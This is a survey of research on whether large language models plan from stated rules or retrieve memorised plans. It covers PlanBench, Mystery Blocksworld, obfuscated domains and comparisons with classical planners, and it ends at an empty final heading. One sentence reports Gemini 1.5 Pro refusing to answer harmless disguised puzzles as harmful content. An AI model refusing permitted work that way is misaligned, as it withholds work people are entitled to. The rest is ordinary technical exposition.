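# Testing whether AI systems can plan in newly made worlds with unfamiliar rules

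## Planning, plan retrieval and the idea of a world with new rules

Planning, in artificial intelligence, is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a desired one. For most of the field's history, researchers used planners, which are search programs that take a formal description of a problem and look for a solution. Since 2022 researchers have also given planning problems to large language models. These are programs that have learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next word, and they write answers by predicting one word after another. Their training text includes many plans, puzzle solutions and how-to guides. A model that produces a good plan may therefore have worked it out from the rules of the situation or adapted one from its training text, and the plan looks the same in both cases.

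One way to tell whether an AI system is planning or retrieving a stored plan is to put it in a world whose rules are new, so that no stored plan fits. Researchers have built such worlds from disguised block-stacking puzzles, randomly generated rule sets, altered board games and video games without instructions. They disagree about what success or failure in these worlds shows, partly because they mean different things by "new".

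### States, actions and goals

Classical planning, the simplest version of the problem, assumes a world where nothing is random or hidden. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts it changes. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) divides these into add effects, which are facts that become true, and delete effects, which are facts that become false. Its running example is Blocksworld, a decades-old toy domain in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. To put a block down, the arm must be holding it. The action adds the facts that the block is on the table, that nothing is on top of it and that the arm is empty, and it deletes the fact that the arm is holding the block. Any fact not listed in the effects stays the same.

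*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a planning task by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function γ, a starting state s₀ and a set of goal states G. The function γ represents the dynamics, the rules for how each action changes the world. γ(s, a) is the state that results from doing a in s, and it is undefined if the preconditions of a are not met in s. A plan is executable if each action is possible in the state produced by the actions before it, and valid if it is executable and ends in a goal state. Some tasks have no valid plan, and a good planner should recognize when this is the case.

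Researchers usually write such tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues drew up for a planning competition (*PDDL*, 1998). A domain file defines the types of object, the facts that can be true of them, and the actions with their preconditions and effects. A second file gives one particular problem, or instance, with its objects, starting state and goal. In an example from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, 2025), the domain includes the rule that trucks can drive between connected cities, and the instance includes a truck in Paris with a package bound for London.

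The language was meant to express only what its designers called the "physics" of a domain, with no advice on which action to use for which goal. In the manual's example, a briefcase, a dictionary and a paycheck are at home, with the paycheck inside the briefcase. The goal is to have the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck still at home. Moving the briefcase moves whatever is in it, so the paycheck has to come out and the dictionary has to go in before the briefcase leaves the house. The notation suits a test of planning because the file doesn't contain this plan, and a solver given only the file has to work out the order of the steps itself.

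Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A plan validator takes the domain, the instance and a proposed plan, runs the plan one action at a time, and checks the preconditions at each step and the goal at the end. The usual one is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox first built for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004). If a plan fails, VAL can also show what is wrong and suggest a repair. A validator needs no answer key and accepts any plan that works, including one that nobody had thought of. This is very useful for newly made worlds, because a program can produce thousands of problems without anyone having to solve them by hand first.

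### A world with three actions

Here is a domain small enough to solve on paper. It has four possible facts, P, Q, R and G. At the start only P holds, and the goal is G.

| Action | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | P | Q | P |
| b | P | R | nothing |
| c | Q and R | G | nothing |

It is natural to plan backwards from the goal. The textbook chapter *Regression Planning* gives the rule for each backward step. If an action is the last step in reaching a set of facts g, then everything the action needs must hold beforehand, along with everything in g that the action does not supply. An action that deletes something in g cannot be the last step.

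Only c adds G, so c comes last, and Q and R must both hold before it. Suppose b comes just before c. It adds R and needs P, so P and Q must both hold before b. But only a adds Q, a deletes P, and no action restores P, so b cannot come just before c. Suppose instead that a comes just before c. It adds Q and needs P, so P and R must both hold before a. Action b adds R and needs only P, which is true at the start, so the plan is b, a, c.

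Running it forwards confirms this. The facts that hold are first P, then P and R, then Q and R, and finally Q, R and G.

Starting with action a leads to a dead end after one move, although it looks just as sensible because a is possible at once and produces something the goal requires. After a, Q is the only fact left. Actions a and b both need P, and c needs R, so no action is possible.

This small world requires planning, not just a list of useful actions, because its two subgoals interfere. The plan "do a" achieves Q and the plan "do b" achieves R, but combining them in the wrong order fails. Pollock (1998), in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, calls this destructive interference and treats it as a central problem for any planner that splits a goal into parts. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, draws a related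 distinction between knowing a domain's actions and usual recipes and assembling them into a plan that will run. He complains that many papers reporting planning by language models had shown only the knowledge. For example, a "wedding plan" that nobody executes can list all the right steps without anyone checking whether one step spoils another.

### Two ways to arrive at a plan

Means-end inference uses what actions do in the situation at hand to work out which of them would bring about a goal. The backward search above is one form of it, which Pollock traces to Aristotle. Searching forwards also counts, for instance by trying a, seeing that it leads nowhere and going back to try b. Both count because the choice of actions depends on the rules of this particular world.

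Plan retrieval means producing a plan by recalling or lightly adapting one seen in training. Kambhampati describes language models as doing "approximate retrieval", in which they rebuild likely continuations word by word, mixing pieces of what they were trained on. On this account, they can produce a plan that appears nowhere in the training text without having worked anything out.

In a familiar domain, a system could produce a correct plan by inference or by retrieval. Kambhampati compares this to the job-interview question of why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who heard it may have had to think, but a good answer today mostly shows that the candidate has read lists of interview questions. Blocksworld has a similar stock answer, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This solves any ordinary Blocksworld problem, though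 not always in the fewest moves, so a system that had merely absorbed it would look like a competent planner. A validator cannot detect this, because it tests the plan and not where the plan came from. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, for example, measure "means-ends reasoning" by whether the plan reaches the goal, which is a sound measure of success but cannot by itself separate inference from retrieval.

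Changing the rules can distinguish planning from plan retrieval. If the three-action world is changed so that b deletes P instead of a, the correct plan becomes a, b, c, and the old plan of b, a, c gets stuck after its first step. A system that had stored the old plan fails, while one that reasons from the table finds the new world no harder than the original.

(The boundary is less sharp than two definitions make it look. Someone who has learned to leave until last any action that destroys what other actions need has learned it somewhere, yet still has to read the rules to see which action that is. A general method applied to the rules at hand is inference in the sense used here; a recipe tied to one domain is closer to retrieval.)

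Contamination and the arrival of reasoning models also affect all such tests. Contamination is the presence in training data of test material, or of material close enough to give the answers away. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reasoning or Reciting?* that contamination gets worse as models grow, because larger training sets are more likely to include the test and larger models can memorise more of it. Reasoning models are language models trained further to write out a long stretch of working before they answer, which lets them try a step, find that it fails and go back. Reading this working may not show whether the model planned, because a written rationale need not reflect the computation that produced the answer, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note.

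### Five degrees of newness

The mildest kind of novelty is a new instance of a known domain, where the rules stay the same and only the objects, starting state and goal differ. Corrêa and colleagues produced 45 new problems in each of eight competition domains, including some Blocksworld problems with hundreds of blocks. New instances prevent a system from recalling a particular answer, but it can still use a known recipe, such as taking every stack apart.

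PlanBench includes copies of its domains that keep the same rules but replace the names of actions and objects with misleading words or random strings. The version of Blocksworld with misleading names became known as Mystery Blocksworld. This renaming is called obfuscation, and it leaves the copy isomorphic to the original, meaning that the two differ only in their names. An ordinary planner does equally well on both because it never uses the meanings of the words. Any drop in a language model's performance on the copy therefore comes from losing the original names.

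Another kind of test changes one rule in a familiar domain. Wu and colleagues swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess and asked whether short openings were legal. They also asked the model where those pieces now stood, to catch cases in which it had missed the change. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, add a single sentence to Blocksworld problems. In one problem, a red block sits on a blue block, a yellow block stands beside them, and the task is to reverse the pair. This normally takes four actions. If whoever moves the red block must move the yellow one immediately afterwards, the plan needs six. If instead no stack may ever be more than one block high, there is no plan. The usual four-action answer is wrong under either rule, even though the problem still uses the usual Blocksworld terms. A changed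 rule may still appear in the training data, though. Wu and colleagues say that their chess position occurs in a real variant of the game, and that they did not aim to find conditions absent from the training data.

A test can also state a whole new set of rules, as the three-action world above does for anyone who has not seen it before. *Reasoning Core* (2025) describes a generator, a program that produces problems automatically and with some randomness. It makes up the planning domain as well as the instance. The actions have names such as "action_0", and the prompt lists what each one requires and does. A new domain can still be easy. In one sample problem from *Reasoning Core*, a single action makes a single fact true of an object, the goal is to make that fact true of two objects, and the solution is to do the action twice. Solving this problem shows very little about planning, even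 though no one could have memorised the domain.

The last step is to withhold the rules, so that the player must discover them. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), models see a few examples of legal play, in settings that include chess, dice games and blackjack, and must state the hidden rules. The games of ARC-AGI-3 go further and let the player discover the rules by acting. This adds a difficulty, because a reasonable experiment can put the goal out of reach. In the three-action world, a player who doesn't know the rules might try action a to see what it does, but this uses up P and makes the goal unreachable on that attempt. A player who gets stuck this way may be excellent at planning but not yet know the rules.

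These degrees do not form a strict order, since a designer can both rename a domain and change one of its rules. How new a world is also depends on what a given system was trained on, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

### Three kinds of test world

Formal planning domains are the oldest test worlds and the easiest to check. PlanBench has a typical set-up, with a PDDL domain, a generator that makes random instances, a translator that turns them into plain English and the model's answer back into formal steps, and a validator. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues keep the PDDL hidden and give the model only a prose description of the domain, including requirements such as a server needing spare capacity before it can take on more data. In one version of their tasks, the model returns a complete plan or declares the task impossible. In the other, it acts step by step and can check the current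 state at any time, but fails immediately if it attempts an action whose preconditions are not met.

Invented games allow tests with a wider range of rules. In general game playing, a branch of research, a program receives a game's formal rules and must play from those alone, without preparation for that particular game. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) applies this format to language models. The rules specify how the game begins, which moves are legal and what each move changes, and the model has to use them to work out legal moves or later positions. Some versions disguise the names, because a model might move a piece called "rook" as in chess even if the rules differ. Predicting positions is only part of planning. Other games require all of it, and give the player a screen, some controls and a level to finish.

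In a text world, the player reads a description of a room, its exits and its objects, types a command, and reads what happens. In CoinCollector, a game from 2019, the task is to find a coin in a house, and the only actions are moving and picking up. The player of the original game cannot see the whole house, so they have to explore before they can make a complete plan. Huang and colleagues turned it into an ordinary planning problem by exploring each house beforehand and writing its full layout, of between 3 and 11 rooms, into the description. The same house can therefore test planning alone or planning together with exploration. Everyday words make text worlds easy to follow, but they also let a model use what it already knows about houses from its training data.

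## The view that failure in disguised domains shows plan retrieval

Renaming everything in a planning domain leaves its rules unchanged, so a system that works out its plans from the rules should do equally well on the disguised copy. Language models did much worse on the copy. Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam and their colleagues at Arizona State University concluded that the models had not been working from the rules in the original domain either, and that their correct plans there came from patterns in the training text.

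The check is older than language models. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, trace it to Drew McDermott, who brought disguised domains into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to find out whether the competing planners worked in any domain or only in those their programmers had prepared them for. He had already complained, in a 1976 paper quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), about researchers who misled themselves about what a program did by calling its main loop "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether anyone was still convinced.

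### Why new names should make no difference

Suppose D is a planning problem and r is a renaming that gives every action, fact and object in D a unique new name. Each precondition and effect in the disguised problem r(D) matches one in D. An action is therefore possible in r(D) exactly when its counterpart is possible in D, and it makes the corresponding changes. Since this holds at every step of a plan, a plan p solves D if and only if the renamed plan r(p) solves r(D).

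The rules list everything an action requires and does, so planning doesn't require the everyday meaning of a word like "stack". A system that does worse without the word was using something it had learned in training.

Comparing a system's scores on the two versions requires no knowledge of the training data, which companies rarely disclose. Each system also attempts the same problems in both versions, so the difficulty of the problems can't explain the gap between its scores.

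One weakness of this view is that a system could work from the rules and still make more mistakes when the words are strange, much as someone who adds well might make mistakes with unfamiliar numerals. A moderate drop in performance would fit this explanation, but the drop to almost nothing that the group found in 2023 fits it badly.

### One action under three sets of names

The main test set in PlanBench has 600 Blocksworld problems, which use three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 steps to solve. Each prompt starts by listing the actions and stating what each one requires and changes, so a model never has to guess the rules. The table shows the action of picking up a block in the plain version and two disguised versions, with the random strings cut to their first four characters.

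| | Plain | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up a block | attack an object | u64y… an object |
| Needs | block is clear, block is on the table, hand is empty | province, planet, harmony | tv30…, af9t…, cql4… |
| Adds | hand is holding the block | pain | a46z… |
| Deletes | all three needs | all three needs | all three needs |

Suppose block B sits on block C and the goal is to have C on B. In plain Blocksworld, the plan is to unstack B from C, put B down, pick up C and stack it on B. When misleading words replace the usual ones, B "craves" C at the start, and the same plan is to feast B from C, succumb B, attack C and overcome C from B.

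The English words in the disguised version keep their everyday associations. Some of these happen to fit the rules, as when an attack causes pain and ends harmony. But harmony returns when an object "succumbs", which the word's everyday meaning does not suggest. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, got no answers to these problems from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which treated them as harmful content.

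Random strings have no such associations, so a model that fails on them has not been misled by the words. But it must copy 16-character codes correctly and keep them apart. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) avoids both misleading words and long codes by using short neutral labels such as "pred7" and "act3", though it still includes a Mystery Blocksworld test.

### Results before reasoning models

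In the first version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, from February 2023, models of the GPT-3 generation produced working plans only about 3% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 did much better on plain Blocksworld, solving 210 of 600 problems when given just the rules and the problem. It solved only 1 when misleading words replaced the original terms, and none when random strings replaced them.

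Adding a worked example to the prompt raised the disguised scores to 26 and 12. When the example also gave the state before and after each action, GPT-4 solved 54 of the problems with misleading words, about a quarter of the 214 it solved in plain Blocksworld with the same help. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave 50 people one plain Blocksworld problem each, and 39 found a valid plan. None of the 50 tried the disguised version, which people may also find hard.

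Further experiments make it hard to attribute the collapse to slips. In one, the researchers took 50 problems with plain wording and 50 with misleading words, all of which GPT-4 had failed. They ran its plans through the validator VAL, told the model what was wrong and asked again, up to 15 times. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the plain problems but only 5 of those with misleading words. If the failures with misleading words had been slips in applying rules GPT-4 could otherwise follow, the corrections should have fixed more of them.

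The researchers also tested whether GPT-4's plans were useful even when they were wrong. They gave the plans to LPG, a planner that repairs a draft until it works. On plain Blocksworld, GPT-4's plans reduced LPG's search to an average of 8.9 steps, compared with 15.8 when it started from an empty plan. They didn't help on the version with misleading words, where LPG needed 16.1 steps starting from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 from an empty one.

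Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 failed because it didn't see that the disguised problems were about blocks. They added a key to the prompt explaining, for example, that "harmony" meant an empty hand and "attack" meant picking a block up from the table. The prompt also suggested thinking in terms of blocks and translating back at the end. Language models translate well, and GPT-4 could already solve about a third of the plain problems, so the researchers predicted that a model able to combine the two skills would close most of the gap. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems, even though it had both skills and the key. I find no comparable result in the other experiments.

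Even on plain Blocksworld, GPT-4's successes did not look much like planning. One PlanBench task gives the model a state and a list of legal actions and asks for the resulting state. The model only has to apply the rules in order, without any search, yet Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 got just 191 of 600 right. GPT-4 also did not do reliably better on planning problems with shorter solutions, which require less search.

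Later models improved on the plain problems but hardly at all on the disguised ones. By September 2024, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B could solve 376 of the plain problems and 5 of those with misleading words. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve 329 of the plain problems and none of those with misleading words. If these models had become better at working from rules, both scores should have risen. The Arizona group concluded that the models were still retrieving plans.

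### The partial success of o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the group had results within about a week. The table gives the number of problems solved, out of 600, when the prompt contained no worked example.

| System | Plain | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not reported |
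| o1-mini | 340 | 115 | 21 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |
| Fast Downward, an ordinary planner | 600 | 600 | 600 |

o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. The smaller o1-mini did slightly worse than LLaMA on plain Blocksworld but solved 23 times as many problems with misleading words, so the plain scores barely reflected whatever OpenAI had changed.

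The group generated new random strings for this evaluation, in case the published version with misleading words was in o1's training data. They also changed the prompt format, so it is unclear how much of the further drop the strings caused. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and plane, where o1-preview solved 94% of the plain problems and 52% of those with random names.

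The researchers had described earlier models as "approximate retrievers", but they wrote that OpenAI seemed to have trained o1 to be an "approximate reasoner". They thought it different enough to need a new name, "large reasoning model". They still concluded that the gains were neither general nor robust. By the invariance argument, renaming should not affect a system's score, but it lowered o1-preview's by 45 percentage points.

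Their other evidence was that o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 harder problems in plain Blocksworld, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. A small, constant chance of error at each step would not explain such a large drop from its 97.8% success rate on the original problems. Even if those had averaged only 4 steps, a 40-step plan would be ten times as long, and the expected success rate would be 0.978 to the tenth power, or about 80%. However, more blocks make each step harder to get right, and o1-preview seemed to have a limit on the length of its working, which Valmeekam and colleagues say may have lowered its scores.

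They also made 100 problems impossible by adding one condition to the goal. On plain Blocksworld, o1-preview identified 27 as impossible and produced a full plan for 54. In one case it argued that a condition met partway through the plan should still count at the end. With random strings it identified only 16, and it wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

### A planner that answered with the wrong actions

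This evidence for retrieval is all indirect, because a failed plan does not show where the successful ones came from. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) make a more direct case in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*. They worked at the University of Melbourne, separately from the Arizona group, and criticised some of that group's work for counting only fully correct plans, which misses smaller improvements.

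Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a small open language model, on planning problems and their solutions, with 4,000 examples from each of eight domains. Its plans were valid for 98.5% of new Blocksworld problems of familiar length and 13.5% of longer ones. When Blocksworld was described with misleading words, none of its plans could be carried out, so 0% were valid.

The model often ignored the disguised actions, such as "attack" and "feast", and answered with those of the original Blocksworld, such as "pick up" and "put down". It did this even when the researchers gave it the first correct action as a hint. Its answers often made sense as sequences of moves in ordinary Blocksworld, but they were not translations of a correct plan. The objects in them did not correspond one to one with those in the problem, and some, such as "object 1", did not exist in either version.

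Huang and colleagues offer an optimistic interpretation in which the model connected the disguised domain with the original. Even so, this would be a clear case of plan retrieval, because the model would have recognised the type of problem and then produced a familiar-looking plan without attending to its details.

The same model also solved no problems in two domains absent from its extra training, but in one of them, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, 35% of its plans could at least be carried out. So it did better on unpractised rules in ordinary words than on rules it had practised heavily but that were now disguised in strange words. The researchers tried eleven combinations of training methods, including shuffling the order of the rules and rewarding the model for better plans. Some helped in the new domains, but none raised the score on disguised problems above 0%.

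This is strong evidence that one small model relied on recall, which its training on thousands of short plans would have encouraged. Much larger models with broader training may behave differently.

### What would count against the view

In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) of the Arizona group report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved 97% of the plain problems and 42.6% of those with misleading words. They call o1 and R1 a clear step up from earlier models, but still give retrieval a large role in explaining the improvement.

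Developers train such models by having them write many attempted solutions to a problem. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely in future. Repeating this gradually builds the results of checking into the model's first guesses, which Kambhampati and colleagues describe as "compiling reasoning into retrieval". The method works only if the model sometimes guesses correctly to begin with, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. They expect it to have limits. For instance, a model trained to multiply numbers up to a certain length soon stops making good guesses as the numbers get longer, so developers have to repeat the process for larger problems.

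This explanation makes the view harder to refute. In 2023, success in disguised domains would have counted against retrieval. But if training on checked solutions lets a model retrieve them later, it might succeed in a disguised domain because it has practised on similar puzzles with strange names. A good score on Mystery Blocksworld would then no longer be enough to show that a model plans from the rules.

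The group does not give a score that would change their minds, but their arguments imply that in a convincing result, a model would do equally well whatever names were used and would stay accurate on problems much larger than those it had trained on. The gap between original and disguised names has narrowed. Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 205 tasks with the original names and 152 with obfuscated ones. In 2025 Kambhampati and his co-authors wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models depended little enough on the content of their training data to have moved beyond approximate retrieval.

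Proponents of this view also don't accept a model's written working as proof that it plans. When o1-preview solved a disguised problem, it sometimes listed the preconditions and effects of every action, which looks like means-end inference. But in 2025 Kambhampati's laboratory trained a model on incorrect or irrelevant text in place of correct working, and it performed no worse on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati compares the working to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

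In July 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models fell between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. Most of the time, he said, they "probably are not learning the algorithm". He considered the question open, and he called these "wondrous times" when asked about an OpenAI model's solution to a famous open problem in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who was much less patient with the critics, said that a well-known set of negative results from Apple reflected a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards did not have the problem.

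## The view that frontier models now plan from the rules they are given

Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp, who study classical planners, tested leading language models on renamed domains and very large problems, the two challenges that the Arizona group's arguments call for. The best model solved slightly more problems than any classical planner in the comparison, and its total fell by only 6% when random strings replaced the original names.

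In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) write that they are not claiming language models can replace planners, but that they see hints of better symbolic reasoning in the results. The first version compared three models with one planner. In 2026 they added newer models and a stronger planner, and retitled the paper *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*.

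### Eight domains and 360 new problems

The domains come from the Learning Track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planners that learn from examples. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new problems for each of the eight domains, similar in size to the competition's. These problems are unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data, although nobody can rule it out.

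Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, so it could not run a planner or write a program to search for the answer. The prompt contained the PDDL files for the domain and the problem, a checklist of common mistakes, and solved examples from two other domains. A problem counted as solved only if the validator VAL accepted the plan. The obfuscated version replaced all names with random strings.

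The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each problem. The standard one, LAMA, searches forward from the starting state and uses estimates of the remaining distance to the goal to decide where to look next. In this experiment, it stopped at the first valid plan.

| System | Original names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |
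| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than the best planner with the original names and 3 fewer when random strings replaced them. Each problem was attempted only once, so gaps this small could easily reverse on a rerun, and the result is best treated as a draw. GPT-5 still solved about 26% fewer problems after the renaming, and DeepSeek-R1 about 41% fewer.

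The results also vary a great deal by domain. The next table compares GPT-5 with LAMA, out of 45 problems each.

| Domain | Task | Size | LAMA | GPT-5, original names | GPT-5, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | rearrange stacks | 5–477 blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 4–284 children | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | paint a pattern on a floor | 12–899 tiles | 10 | 10 | 3 |
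| Miconic | take passengers to their floors by elevator | 1–470 passengers | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | collect samples and images on a planet | 1–29 rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | push boxes onto target squares | 1–78 boxes | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts | 1–474 spanners | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | deliver packages by road | 3–49 vehicles | 33 | 27 | 21 |

GPT-5 drew level with LAMA because of Childsnack and Spanner. In the other six domains together, LAMA solved 171 problems and GPT-5 solved 122.

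A language model can outperform a strong planner on Spanner problems. In these, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate with loose nuts, and each spanner he finds on the way works only once. He can't go back, so he has to pick up enough spanners before he reaches the gate. The planner LAMA estimates the distance to the goal partly by solving a simplified problem in which no action ever makes a fact false. One spanner can then be reused forever, so the simplified problem has no penalty for walking past the others. LAMA's longest Spanner plan had 21 steps, while GPT-5 solved every problem in the set.

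Gemini 2.5 Pro's small overall drop combines gains totalling 23 problems in four domains with losses totalling 32 in the other four. In Blocksworld, it solved 28 problems when the names were random strings, compared with 21 under the original names. Corrêa and colleagues found that it wrote out much more reasoning on the obfuscated problems, which they interpret as extra effort to make up for the missing meanings. Strange names may therefore have helped in some domains by making the model reason for longer, though some of the changes are surely due to chance.

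### Long plans and the limits of recall

The PlanBench problems that GPT-4 and o1-preview attempted had three to five blocks and took at most 16 steps. Corrêa and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that language models had produced several valid plans of more than 500 steps, and the revision includes one of 1,729 steps.

No model could have memorised plans for problems of this kind. Ten blocks can be arranged on a table in 58,941,091 ways, and each problem pairs a starting arrangement with a goal. With 477 blocks, the number of ways to order a single tower has more than 1,000 digits.

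Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" doesn't require a stored copy of the whole plan. But a single illegal action invalidates a plan, and whether an action is legal depends on everything before it. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being right, a 500-step plan would work less than 1% of the time. To have an even chance of completing 1,729 steps, a model would need an error rate of about one in 2,500 steps. To be that accurate, it would need to track the changing state or do something equivalent, which GPT-4 could not do reliably even for short sequences.

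This calculation exaggerates the difficulty somewhat, because long plans in these domains are repetitive. Taking apart a tall stack means alternating between two actions, and a model that gets the first fifty pairs right will probably get the next fifty right too. So the long plans are good evidence that the models can apply rules accurately over many steps, but weaker evidence that they can find an unfamiliar method.

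### The trend across model generations

GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, solved 20 problems with the original names and none with random strings in their place. GPT-5, released that August, solved 205 with the original names and 152 with random strings. GPT-5 is a reasoning model and GPT-4.1 is not, so much of the improvement probably comes from the long reasoning GPT-5 writes before it answers.

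The two Gemini models are easier to compare because both are reasoning models. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number of solved problems rose by 58% both with the original names and with random strings. If the newer model had improved mainly by learning from more text about elevators and blocks, the score with the original names should have risen faster. This happened with the non-reasoning models of 2023 and 2024, whose progress on plain Blocksworld hardly carried over to the disguised version.

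The trend doesn't show what caused the improvement. Researchers had been publishing obfuscated planning problems since 2022, so developers could have trained their models on similar ones.

We can also learn little from it about value for money. Corrêa and colleagues paid about $100 to run GPT-5 and $9 to run DeepSeek-R1. LAMA needed one processor core and 8 GiB of memory, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Seipp said in a talk abstract that frontier models now beat even the strongest classical planners in several domains, but that using one as the planner is "still rarely the best choice". The talk was at the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), part of ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning. He prefers to have the model write parts of a planner, which run faster and can come with guarantees. Katz, Kokel and colleagues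 (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, also favour using models to build planners. These are arguments about engineering, and they don't show that models can't plan, even if using them to plan is slow and expensive.

### New problems under public rules

The main objection to the experiment is that only the problems were new. All eight rule sets were public, so a model could have learned a recipe for each domain during training and applied it to the new problems. For Spanner, the recipe is to pick up every spanner on the way to the gate and then use a different one on each nut. Random names don't fully prevent this, because a model can sometimes still recognize the domain, as Corrêa and colleagues saw in some of the written reasoning.

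GPT-5's results fit this explanation fairly well. It did best in Spanner, Childsnack and Miconic, where a simple routine is enough. It did much worse in Sokoban and Floortile, where a bad move can be impossible to undo and no short routine covers every layout. Rovers is an exception, because GPT-5 solved only 14 of those problems even though a planner can mostly deal with the goals one at a time.

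The best reply is that a model needs more than a recipe to produce a plan. Once the names are random strings, only the structure of the problem distinguishes picking up a spanner from making a sandwich. To choose the right recipe, a model must work out what each action does from its preconditions and effects. It must then apply the recipe to the objects in the particular problem, without an error, for perhaps hundreds of steps. The small fine-tuned model that answered disguised Blocksworld problems with "pick up" and "put down" recognised the domain but ignored the details, and it scored zero.

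This reply refutes the claim that the models only match familiar words, because Gemini 3.1 Pro could not have solved 231 obfuscated problems without using the rules in the prompt. But the experiment doesn't show that it could devise a method for a domain where it had no existing method to start from.

### Blocksworld as a graph

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long, so their totals don't show whether the models can find the shortest one. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this with the company's own Gemini 3 Pro in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. They also disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly than renaming would.

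One of their easiest problems has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks lie on top of block 3 and three on top of block 16. Moving each of these ten to the table takes two actions, and moving block 3 takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22 steps. In general, the shortest plan for n goal blocks has 2·Σd(b) + 2(n − 1) steps, where d(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b. The prompt lists the facts in scrambled order, so the model first has to reconstruct the towers.

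The disguised version describes Blocksworld in terms of a graph instead of stacking, but its rules still match the original's one for one. The table becomes the root of the graph, each block becomes a node, and the robot arm becomes a "transfer node" with room for one link. The four actions become operations that detach nodes from the graph and attach them elsewhere.

In one series of problems, Bohnet and colleagues increased the number of goal blocks from 4 to 220. LAMA began to fail at about 25. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. It also found shortest plans in the graph version, but began to fail at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150. When the researchers increased the height and number of towers and the number of goals together, the largest problems the model solved were in the graph version.

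The comparison with classical planners is less impressive than it sounds. Bohnet and colleagues gave the planners only 60 seconds per problem, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved nothing in that time. They also arranged the goal blocks so that the model could dig out each one separately, which lets a simple routine produce the shortest plan without any search.

With two goal blocks in each tower, which made the order of moves matter more, Gemini 3 Pro still solved about 58% of the problems but found the shortest plan for only 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. Even in the original series, it found the shortest plan for only 21%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that its successful plans were always the shortest possible.

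Bohnet and colleagues also counted the tokens, or word fragments, in the model's working. Successful plans took about 47 tokens per step whatever their length, and failures clustered among the longest stretches of working. The researchers take this as evidence that the model simulates the plan one step at a time. This is reasonable evidence of step-by-step work, but a model following a memorised routine would also write more for a longer plan. If the model were really searching through alternatives, the number of tokens per step would usually rise as plans got longer. The researchers concede that they "cannot rule out just repetitive pattern application".

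### Programs that solve every problem in a domain

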